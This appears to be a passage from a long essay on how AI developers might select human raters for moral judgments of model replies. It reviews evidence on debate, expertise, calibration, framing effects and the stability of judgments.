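The evidence on amplification, which comes from AI judges, is mixed. Carro and colleagues instructed AI models to hold a true or a false background belief before they judged a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after the debate with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, as amplification would predict. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with a false belief. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both began at about 85%. After debate, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. A judge's starting accuracy is evidently a poor guide to which side of a threshold the judge is on.

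If a threshold exists, it may rise as models grow stronger, so a rater who is good enough to judge one model may not be good enough to judge its successor. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which every oversight method tested succeeded less often as the AI system being overseen grew stronger.

### Substitutes for an answer key

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) notes that debate experiments have mostly used questions with established answers. A developer could pick the people who do best on such questions and hope that their skill transfers to moral ones. Irving and Askell thought the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer between subjects even where knowledge doesn't. A good score would show that a rater can follow an argument and catch a liar, but not that they can weigh the mother's attachment to her home against the son's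 exhaustion. The test is more useful for ruling out skills that don't transfer. If people who judge history debates well are no better than others at judging science debates, there is little reason to expect them to be better at judging moral ones.

Sometimes a developer has part of an answer key. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to employers, some with White-sounding names and some with African American-sounding ones. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. A developer could show raters the deposit dispute twice, some weeks apart, changing the tenant's and landlord's names the second time to suggest different ethnic groups. A rater whose verdict changes with the names has probably made a mistake at least once. But a rater who sides with the landlord every time would pass, so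 this test misses other kinds of unfairness.

**People given longer to think.** A developer could give some raters a week for each case, then check which other raters' quick verdicts match theirs. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, offers a reason to trust the slower group. Before an important moral decision, people gather facts, look for their own biases and talk to others because they expect to judge better afterwards. They can often then name something they had missed, which Lohmar thinks makes it implausible that they are merely overconfident. But someone who has spent a week looking for excuses can also name new considerations. The test also can't show that time to reflect improves judgment, because it assumes that it does.

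**Experts.** Comparing raters with experts has a similar defect. If a developer picks experts for their knowledge, the developer can't use their verdicts to test whether knowledge helps. Lohmar argues that moral philosophers are more reliable than the average person because they have more time for moral questions and training in arguments, concepts and theories. McGrath's point about disagreement still applies, since philosophers from different schools may give a developer different answer keys. Comparison with experts is safer for the factual parts of a case, such as what the contract allowed the landlord to deduct.

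Another possible test is convergence, meaning whether the selected raters agree with one another more than other people do. But the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether raters are accurate. Suppose two raters work separately on questions with two possible answers, and each is right 90% of the time. They will both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Two raters who are each right only 10% of the time will also agree on 82%.

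Majority voting can amplify either accuracy or error, as Irving and Askell note. If five independent raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons. In panels of three copies of the same AI model, Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority only 8.2%. Minority judges who had been told the truth gave up the correct answer more often (25.8%) than misinformed minority judges adopted it (17.7%). People may behave differently, but a developer who wants to use agreement as evidence should collect the raters' verdicts before they discuss the questions.

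**Other raters' predictions.** In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest rewards people for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

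The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 40% of raters prefer reply B, and every rater had predicted 25%. Each rater who chose B gets ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while each rater who chose A gets ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, despite being in the majority.

On factual questions, this method can reward people who know something that others don't. People who think Sydney is the capital of Australia expect almost everyone to say Sydney. Those who know it is Canberra expect many people to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a low share for Canberra, and its actual share can be higher than predicted even if most people answer Sydney. A moral opinion can be more common than predicted for other reasons. If a prejudice is more common than people suppose, the raters who admit to it will score well. Under Prelec's assumptions, people do best by answering honestly as long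 as others do too, so the method is useful for finding out what raters really think, but honest raters can still have poor judgment.

### Predicting where a random sample ends up

A stronger test would ask whether the first judgments of selected people predict where a random sample of the public ends up after deliberating. It could work like this:

1. Recruit a random sample of people, measure the criterion in each of them, and record their quick verdicts on 100 pairs of AI replies.
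2. Recruit a separate random sample and record its quick verdicts on the same pairs. Then give these people time, balanced information and a chance to discuss the cases, as organisers of deliberative polls do, and record their final verdicts.
3. From the first sample, form one panel of people who meet the criterion and another of the same size at random.
4. Compare each panel's majority verdicts with the final majority verdicts of the sample that deliberated.

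The most informative pairs are those where deliberation changes the majority's answer. On the others, a panel can score well by sharing the public's first impressions. Suppose the majority's answer changes on 20 of the 100 pairs, and the selected panel had already given the new answer on 14 of these, compared with only 5 for the random panel. The selected panel would then have quickly reached more of the answers that the public reached only after deliberation. It would also have to do well on the other 80 pairs, since a group of contrarians could get the 14 by disagreeing with the public about everything.

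This test's advantage is that no expert or elite supplies the answer key. It also fits one common view of what developers should aim for. Irving and Askell suggest defining the right answer as the one people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and help avoiding their biases. They are unsure whether people have such a settled answer, and they expect some disagreements to remain after reflection.

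The test assumes that deliberation improves people's judgments on the whole. Carro and colleagues found that group discussion after a debate barely changed people's accuracy on factual questions, from 63.0% to 62.2%, which is some reason for caution. The organisers' choice of information can also sway the verdicts, so a developer should run at least two deliberating samples with different organisers. If the samples reach different verdicts, there is no single verdict to predict.

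The selected panel could also appear accurate because of influence. A random sample will include some people who meet the criterion, and if they are articulate or have high status, they may persuade the others. The selected panel would then seem to have predicted the sample's conclusions. Running some discussions without people who meet the criterion would show how much their presence affects the results.

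The test also suits some criteria better than others. Deliberation consists largely of time to reflect and exposure to opposing arguments, so using its results to show that either one helps would again be circular. The test is more promising for subject knowledge, calibration and absence of stakes, provided that the organisers don't also use those criteria to choose who deliberates.

### How much could selection gain?

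Even a criterion that passes may not be worth using. Personnel psychologists estimate the benefit of a hiring test with a short formula, which applies equally well to raters:

expected gain = r × i × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of raters' accuracy, which measures how much their accuracy differs. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the selected people's average criterion score is above everyone's average. The correlation between the criterion and accuracy, r, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the criterion predicts accuracy perfectly. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship between the criterion and accuracy, and the values of i below assume that criterion scores follow a bell curve.

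| Share of raters kept | i | Gain if r = 0.1 | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.08σ | 0.16σ | 0.40σ |
| Top fifth | 1.40 | 0.14σ | 0.28σ | 0.70σ |
| Top twentieth | 2.06 | 0.21σ | 0.41σ | 1.03σ |

With r = 0.2, keeping the top fifth raises average accuracy by 0.28 standard deviations. If accuracy also follows a bell curve, the average selected rater would be at about the 61st percentile of all raters, up from the 50th without selection. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The selected raters would then be right 71.4% of the time, so the developer would gain 1.4 points by turning away four people in five. If r were −0.2, the same selection would lower accuracy by 1.4 points.

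The gain also shrinks when raters become more alike. Judges in the 2024 experiment differed less when they heard two debaters than when they heard one adviser. If better conditions halve σ, they also halve the possible gain from selection.

A developer can choose i and may be able to guess σ, but r has no established value for moral judgment, and measuring it directly would require the missing answer key. The best available substitute is the correlation, a, between the criterion and raters' scores against something like the final verdicts of a deliberating sample. Let b be the correlation between those scores and raters' true moral accuracy. The substitute can mislead because r can be negative even when a and b are both positive. In that case, r is guaranteed to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1, so if a is 0.2, b has to be above 0.98.

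That is the worst case, and r will often have the same sign as a. Whether it does depends on why the criterion predicts the verdicts. Legal knowledge might predict them because it helps people notice what matters in a dispute over a deposit, or because people who know the law tend to share the outlook of whoever wrote the briefing.

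## Do subject knowledge and calibration carry over to moral judgment?

Subject knowledge and calibration are the two criteria that a developer can score with an ordinary test, because factual questions have an answer key. People who do well on such tests may or may not judge moral questions better, and the evidence varies with the kind of knowledge the test measures.

A rater may know the facts of the case, such as what the tenant's contract says. She may have professional expertise, like a housing lawyer's, which covers many cases but tends to bring the profession's habits and loyalties. Or she may have training in ethics, which doesn't teach her about tenancies but is supposed to improve her moral reasoning.

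### Knowing the facts of the case

Learning one fact about a text can change the moral label an annotator gives it. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites a 2019 experiment on texts in African-American English. Annotators were less likely to find a text offensive if the researchers told them that it was in this dialect, or that its author was probably Black. This information presumably improved the labels of annotators who had mistaken ordinary words in the dialect for abuse. It may have made other labels worse, if some annotators became reluctant to call anything by a Black author offensive.

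A developer who wants raters to know a particular fact can tell them. Selecting raters for knowledge makes more sense when the knowledge takes too long to teach, such as what a lawyer learns over years of practice or skill in interpreting evidence.

Skill with evidence has a possible drawback, which Kahan and colleagues tested in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They measured the numeracy (skill with numbers) of about 1,100 American adults and then showed them the results of an invented experiment. For some participants, the experiment was about a skin cream:

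| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. Patients did better without the cream, but someone who looks only at the largest number, 223, might conclude that it works. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public.

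Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem, as expected. On the handgun problem, they did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data favoured their side than when the data went against it. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points. It seems that people checked the arithmetic only when they disliked the tempting answer, and that checking helped only those who could do the arithmetic.

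If this pattern is general, a numeracy test will favour people who are good at reasoning their way to their own side's conclusion. It may not be general, because in 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. The two studies conflict on whether numeracy makes partisanship worse, but neither suggests that it makes people less partisan. A developer who needs raters to interpret statistics has good reason to test their numeracy, as long as it doesn't treat a high score as a sign of fairness.

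### Do hate speech experts know more, or believe something different?

Professional or specialist knowledge is harder to separate from a person's outlook, though this is easiest when the knowledge is about what words mean. In a 2019 study of gang-related tweets, annotators from the communities discussed in the tweets labelled them differently from graduate student researchers. Fleisig and colleagues describe the community annotators' judgments as better informed because these annotators knew how people there used language. Someone who recognises that a threatening-sounding phrase is a line from a song will label it more accurately, whatever their politics.

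A less clear case comes from Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), which compared how experts (feminist and anti-racist activists) and amateurs (workers from a crowdsourcing platform) labelled tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports that the two groups disagreed systematically. The amateurs were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech.

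The activists flagged fewer tweets, which fits the view that they knew more and counts against the simplest political explanation, that activists see racism and sexism everywhere. An inexperienced rater may flag every tweet that contains a slur, while an experienced one recognises when the writer is quoting an abuser, or belongs to the group the slur targets and is using the word affectionately.

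But the experts were also given a particular theory to work with. Their instructions included tests from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016), which describes its criteria as "founded in critical race theory", a school of thought that treats racism as built into laws and institutions, and not only as individual prejudice. A theory can make a rater stricter about some tweets and more lenient about others. For example, someone who thinks racism requires power over the target may not count an insult aimed at a majority group, although a crowd worker might. That would also produce fewer hate speech labels, but because of a contested definition rather than better knowledge.

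Waseem also found that software trained on the experts' labels performed better than software trained on the amateurs' labels. This is only weak evidence that the experts were right, because software learns consistent labels more easily, and people who share a theory will probably apply it consistently even if it is wrong.

The gap probably reflects both knowledge and ideology, and a developer could estimate how much each contributes. It could start by reading the tweets that the amateurs flagged and the experts didn't. If most are quotations, jokes between friends or reclaimed slurs, knowledge explains much of the gap. If most are insults aimed at men or white people, the activists' definition explains more. The developer could also give some crowd workers a guide to slang and context, and give others the activists' definition. Whichever group moves closer to the experts shows which matters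 more. Finally, the developer could recruit people who know the subject equally well but have different politics, such as experienced content moderators who reject the theory.

Raters' outlooks probably affect their judgments. Fleisig and colleagues trained a model to predict how offensive individual annotators would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. Given only the text, its predictions were off by 0.88 points on average. Adding the annotators' demographic details, including their politics, reduced the error to 0.79, and so did adding their answers to a short survey instead. Adding both reduced it to 0.69. The survey asked, among other things, whether toxic content online was a problem and whether the annotator had been a target of it. The first answer is an opinion rather than knowledge of what a particular tweet means, although being a target might teach someone about abuse.

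These figures don't show which annotators were right. Fleisig and colleagues say that only some disagreement arises because the dissenters are better informed or have more at stake. A developer who selects raters for expertise in hate speech should therefore expect to select for certain opinions too, and should test for the knowledge separately where possible. A quiz on what coded phrases mean would test it better than a record of activism would.

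### Does training in ethics help?

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and that philosophical training and experience contribute to it. Philosophers are hardly neutral on this question, though, so it is more useful to look at how they make moral judgments.

Researchers can't score philosophers' moral verdicts for accuracy, but they can test whether the verdicts change with something that should make no difference, such as the order in which two cases appear. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) ran this test on philosophers and two comparison groups in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found that order affected all three groups about equally.

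They then tried to find philosophers who would resist the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The study used three cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, someone can stop it by pulling a lever that drops a person in front of it. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

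Participants who read Switch first gave it an average of 3.2, on the good side of the midpoint. Those who had just read Push or Drop gave it 4.2, slightly on the bad side. Order also changed how many people rated their two cases the same:

| Participants | Rated both cases the same, Switch first | Rated both cases the same, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
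| Everyone who read Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

There are respectable arguments on both sides of whether it is worse to push a man to his death than to divert a boxcar towards him, but the answer shouldn't depend on which case someone reads first. In one study, the order affected philosophers no less than other graduates, and the study was large enough to detect even a fairly small advantage. Ethics specialists appear to have been more affected than other philosophers, though chance could explain that difference.

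The wording of a choice mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them, while program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so each saves 200 on average. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when equivalent options described how many would die. Among the other graduates, the share rose from 43% to 83%, so the philosophers' shift was, if anything, slightly larger.

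It also made no difference whether philosophers said they knew about these problems, had expertise in them or already held a stable opinion. Making people wait 15 seconds and asking them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't help either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they were surprised, and are still inclined to think that enough expertise would help.

One objection is that the two wordings don't mean quite the same thing. People might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option more attractive, and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would make it less attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same pattern should then have appeared in the second scenario each person read, because the wording was the same, but the answers there were closer to an even split. Experts should also have known that the numbers were meant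 to be exact. These are good replies, but they don't rule out every interpretation on which the participants were reasonable.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found slightly more evidence in the experts' favor. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each designed to produce a different framing effect. In one, a man called Carl can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will kill a fisherman on the way. Some participants read that this would result in "the five swimmers being saved" and others that it would result in "the fisherman being killed". The wording significantly changed laypeople's judgments but not the philosophers'.

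Across all five scenarios, framing affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Schwitzgebel asked about the shark result, Wiegmann acknowledged that it would no longer be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once, though he would bet on it replicating. Horvath and Wiegmann think philosophers may have advantages in particular cases, but nobody can tell which cases without running the experiment.

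Most framing effects are smaller than the one in the disease scenario, so moral judgments may be more stable than that scenario suggests. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on whether positive or negative wording changes moral judgments. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for the tendency to publish striking results. If judgments follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 puts the average person who read one wording at about the 59th percentile of those who read the other. Some early claims about philosophers have also failed. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, doubts that the smell of disinfectant sways philosophers' moral judgments or that it matters whether a case is written in the first or the third person.

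Horvath distinguishes two senses of moral expertise. An expert could be a master, whose judgments are far better than a layperson's, or could merely be immune to distractions that mislead other people. Chess has masters in the first sense, since a typical international master loses to an average club player only about 0.6% of the time, according to the chess rating system. Horvath argues that if philosophers were moral masters, their verdicts would differ greatly from laypeople's, and they don't. In his study with Wiegmann, the two groups differed significantly on only two of five cases.

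This argument against mastery is weaker than it looks. If most laypeople already judge a case correctly, an expert who judges it correctly will agree with them. Experts might also reach similar verdicts overall but do better on the few hard cases where laypeople go wrong. The evidence against immunity is stronger because order and wording should not affect anyone's verdict. However, that evidence is only about stability, and a stable rater can still be wrong.

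The studies also test quick verdicts on short stories, which may not be where philosophical training helps most. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and a study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than schoolteachers did. Horvath would prefer philosophers to argue for their verdicts on cases instead of relying on intuition. A developer could make more direct use of philosophers' training by hiring them to find flaws in other raters' reasons.

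Asking philosophers to write the principles is riskier. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who read Switch first later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who read the cases in the opposite order. This result did not recur in the 2015 study (59% and 62%), but philosophers' views on a different principle in that study depended on whether they had read Push or Drop. The other graduates showed no detectable shift on that principle. Philosophers may be better at finding a principle to fit a judgment they have already made, even when that judgment was partly due to the order of the cases. If so, a developer should ask for the principles before showing the cases, or give different experts the cases in different orders.

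A developer can also reduce order effects without selecting raters. If each rater sees the outputs in a random order, the effects will tend to cancel out across raters. The number of outputs may matter too. Horvath describes a 2020 experiment in which expert ethicists' views on pushing someone in front of a train depended on whether they had first seen a version with four extra options. Laypeople's views didn't change significantly. A developer who has raters rank several answers at once, as OpenAI did, should check whether adding a fifth answer changes how they rank the first four.

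### Calibration and the Brier score

Horvath suggests that philosophers have not become immune because they don't get prompt, clear feedback on their judgments. People usually develop real expertise by making many judgments and getting such feedback, as chess players do when they make a bad move. Nobody tells a philosopher that the order of two cases has changed her mind. Forecasters do get this kind of feedback, and they are usually scored with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950.

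Suppose two raters, Ruth and Colin, each answer ten factual questions about tenancy law and say how confident they are in each answer. Both get seven right, but Ruth says she is 70% confident every time and Colin says he is 95% confident. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a rater's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

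| | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each right answer | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 |
| Penalty for each wrong answer | (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 |
| Average over seven right and three wrong | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than Colin's score even though Colin gets most of the questions right.

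When a rater gives the same confidence c every time and is right a fraction f of the time, the score splits neatly into two parts:

Brier score = f(1 − f) + (c − f)²

The second part measures calibration. It is zero for Ruth and (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625 for Colin, which is the whole difference between their scores. The first part depends only on how often they are right. A third rater who gets nine out of ten questions right but is only 75% confident would score 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.11. She is less calibrated than Ruth but still has a much better score, because she knows more. A developer who wants to select for calibration should look at the second part on its own.

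Measuring calibration takes many questions. A rater who is right 70% of the time in the long run will often get anywhere from five to nine right out of ten, so ten questions can expose Colin but not someone who is overconfident by 10 points. With 100 questions, luck typically shifts the score by about 5 points either way.

### What the forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence that people differ reliably in this kind of skill comes from a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as a government falling by a certain date. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. After the first year, they grouped the top 2% of their forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams.

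Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next. If they had only been lucky, most of them would have fallen back towards the average. About an hour of training in how to think about probability made ordinary forecasters' predictions roughly 10% more accurate.

The tournament rewarded accurate predictions, and participants didn't have to judge whether the outcomes would be good or bad. It therefore supports using good forecasters where a moral label depends on a forecast, but little else. The training result may be more useful to a developer than the existence of superforecasters. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, citing research from the same project, suggest that feedback and social support may reduce bias more effectively than lessons in logic.

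### What would it mean for a moral judgment to be calibrated?

The credentials problem also applies to calibration. If a rater is 80% sure that one reply is morally better than another, there is no record to show whether she is right about 80% of such comparisons. But her judgment involves several claims that a developer could score.

Some disagreements between raters are factual. Suppose a man asks an AI model whether he can stop taking a prescribed drug, and the reply tells him how to reduce the dose himself. Two raters agree that the reply is acceptable only if the chance of serious harm is below 10%. One puts the chance at 5% and the other at 30%, so they give opposite labels despite having the same values. If doctors know the actual rate of serious harm among patients who do this, a developer can score both estimates. If its raters had been well-calibrated forecasters, the InstructGPT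 team might have been able to keep its question about potential harm.

Calibration in predicting what follows a reply seems the most useful kind for moral labels, because the predictions have right answers and are clearly connected to the label. Since developers seldom learn what follows a particular reply, they would have to test raters on similar questions with known answers and hope that the skill transfers. That assumes much less than expecting calibration on factual questions to transfer to moral ones.

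A developer could also score raters' predictions of what other people think. If a rater says that 60% of the public would prefer reply B and a survey finds that 75% would, her error is 15 points. A rater who predicts well can warn a developer that a label is more controversial than a small panel's vote suggests. But a rater can predict public opinion accurately and still have poor moral judgment. A defender of slavery in a slaveholding town might have predicted his neighbours' views better than an abolitionist who overestimated how many of them opposed slavery.

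Finally, a rater could predict her own later judgment. She would choose a reply now and estimate the chance that she would make the same choice after a week's thought and a briefing on the case. The developer would then ask her again after both. Rawls would probably have found this version the most interesting, since he expected judges to revise some of their verdicts after reflection. It also tests whether raters know which of their opinions are likely to change, and many may not. In the 2015 study, 40% of philosophers said they had already held a stable opinion about the boxcar problem and the doctrine of double effect, but the order of the cases affected them as much as anyone else.

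A dogmatist can get a perfect score on this test. If he is certain that he will never change his mind, and never does, his Brier score is zero, but that shouldn't count in his favour. A developer would need to compare his score with how he responds to relevant new facts. For example, if a rater based her verdict on the assumption that the contract didn't allow the landlord to keep the deposit, and the briefing shows that it did, she should become less sure of her verdict.

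Rawls's requirement that a judgment feel certain is quite different from all three tests. If we applied it to the tenancy questions, we would keep Colin's answers and discard Ruth's, losing half of the answers without making the rest any more accurate.

Giving confident raters more weight can do even more damage. The standard way to combine independent opinions is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If p is the rater's confidence, Colin's vote has a weight of 2.94 at 95%, and Ruth's has a weight of 0.85 at 70%. Colin would outvote three people like Ruth who disagreed with him, even though his answers are no more reliable than theirs.

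A rater's confidence in a factual premise can still be useful if she is well calibrated, because she is right far more often when she is 95% sure than when she is 60% sure. A developer could therefore first test raters' calibration on facts close to the cases they will judge, and give extra weight only to the factual estimates of those who pass. When those raters are 70% sure of a moral verdict, it would be safer to record the 70% than to round it up to a firm preference or discard it.

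## Does time for reflection improve moral labels?

A developer can't quickly turn a rater into a housing lawyer, but it can easily give her more time. Whether that helps depends partly on what "time for reflection" means, because people use the phrase for several different things:

- Time available is how long the rater could take. Deadlines limit it, and so does paying people by the answer.
- Time spent is how long she actually takes.
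- Reflective disposition is her general tendency to question her first thought. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires and with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer.
- Stability is whether she gives the same answer when she meets the same question again.

Labeling software can log the seconds between a question appearing and the rater's click, but the log doesn't show how much time the rater had available or whether she spent those seconds thinking. A rater who took 40 seconds may have been weighing a mother's wishes against her son's exhaustion, or making coffee. Another may answer in four seconds because she nursed her own mother and has thought about the question for years. The log also can't show whether either rater would give the same answer next week.

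Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to review unusually fast answers. This is a sensible way to catch people who click without reading, but it is much less clear that slower answers are better.

### Do people change their answers because they hurry?

To measure stability, researchers have to ask people the same question more than once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up repeatedly, and the researchers shuffled the order so that people were less likely to notice. They analysed data from 52 people in the larger of their two studies.

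Participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three that divided participants. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

These figures understate how often two labels from the same person will conflict. If a rater makes her usual choice 86% of the time, independently each time, two of her answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. A developer who collects one label per rater can't tell whether that label is the rater's usual choice.

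Hurrying doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On each of the three divisive pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds) than when they stuck to it (6 seconds). Average stability across all six pairs was 93.1%, compared with 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds. After each choice, a window told participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They did so less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs.

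Slower answers were probably less stable because people slow down on close calls, which can go either way, and not because thinking for longer makes people less stable. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to facts such as years of life gained, and used the weights to score both patients in a pair. The closer the two scores were, the less stable the person's answers tended to be. A developer who kept only slow answers could therefore end up with a larger share of close calls and lose many easy judgments that the rater would have repeated.

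A larger study of the same kind, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), complicates this explanation a little. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions and changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. People who answered more slowly were slightly less stable, even after adjusting for how close each call was. But the least stable group, whose answers and apparent priorities both kept changing, answered faster than a group whose answers varied while their priorities stayed much the same. So slower answers can go with either more or less stability, depending on which people are compared.

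Ordinary raters' judgments may be less stable than these figures indicate. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only a third completed three sessions, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious than those who left.

Some of the changes may have been improvements. The participants with the steadiest answers relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should prefer their later labels, but they could also have been getting tired, which would make the earlier ones preferable. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

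### Do people change their minds for good reasons?

An earlier experiment, which Boerstler and colleagues cite, tried to answer this question using six dilemmas like the boxcar cases. A group of 288 people rated each action on a seven-point scale, from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated it again about a week later.

The two sets of ratings correlated at .66. About 49% of ratings changed, by an average of nearly two points, and 14% crossed the midpoint, reversing the person's verdict. More than half of the participants reversed at least one verdict.

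The researchers then brought 241 of these people back for a third round and looked for signs that the changes came from reflection. If someone changes her mind for a good reason, the change should usually last. But the odds of a change in the third round were about three times as high for people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds as for those who hadn't.

How inclined participants were to reflect didn't explain the changes either. They took a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers and filled in questionnaires about open-mindedness and enjoyment of thinking. None of the three scores predicted who would change their ratings, though people who did better on the puzzles reversed theirs slightly less often and people who said they enjoyed thinking did so slightly more often. These results give a developer little reason to select raters by such tests, and average scores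 on them also differ between groups.

Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it with someone, and about 16% said they had. These people accounted for about 17% of the changes between the first two rounds, roughly what one would expect if their reported change of mind had made no difference.

Each test has weaknesses. People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, the questionnaire about enjoying thinking was short and unreliable, and nobody was assigned to reflect. But all three tests suggest that most changes over a week or two are closer to noise than to reconsideration. The problem extends beyond dilemmas about killing one person to save five. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a student project, found that answers to two morality questionnaires were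 about as stable as answers to such dilemmas.

If the changes are noise, a developer can reduce them by asking the same question on different days and taking the majority answer. A rater who makes her usual choice 86% of the time would make it in a majority of three independent answers about 95% of the time. But this triples the cost, and if her usual choice is wrong, the majority answer will be wrong more often than a single answer would be.

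### What happens when people have to stop and think?

The studies so far let people take as long as they liked, so researchers can't separate the effect of reflection from the difficulty of the question. To learn whether reflection improves judgment, they have to assign people different amounts of time to reflect.

In one experiment from *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene had people read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual, protected sex, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that this was morally acceptable. The quality of the argument made little difference when people answered straight away, but those who had to wait two minutes were more accepting of the siblings' behaviour after the strong argument than after the weak one.

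This is the most encouraging result for the criterion, because it shows that time made people more responsive to reasons and didn't just change their answers. But the participants had an argument to think about, which raters comparing two AI replies often lack.

In *On Second Thought* (2021), Markus Kneer and colleagues encouraged people to reflect on philosophical thought experiments, for example by making them wait or asking them to give reasons. These people gave much the same verdicts as those who answered in the usual way. Most of the cases concerned questions such as whether someone knows something, so the result may not apply to moral judgments. Still, it fits with the finding that a 15-second wait did not protect philosophers from order effects.

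The results may differ because time helps when people have something to work through, such as an argument, a contract or a calculation. Without that, they may spend the time confirming their first impression. In the example of the padded expenses, rater 2 changed her mind after receiving ten more minutes and a page on employment law, so it is unclear whether the time alone would have been enough. A developer could test this by giving some raters only the time, some only the page, and some both.

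### Are steadier raters better judges?

A developer could select raters for stability instead of trying to measure reflection. The strongest evidence that this would change moral labels comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who examined two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored replies from language models. In PluriHarms, about 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100.

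Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of these cases to the rater having no real opinion, 14 to an opinion formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

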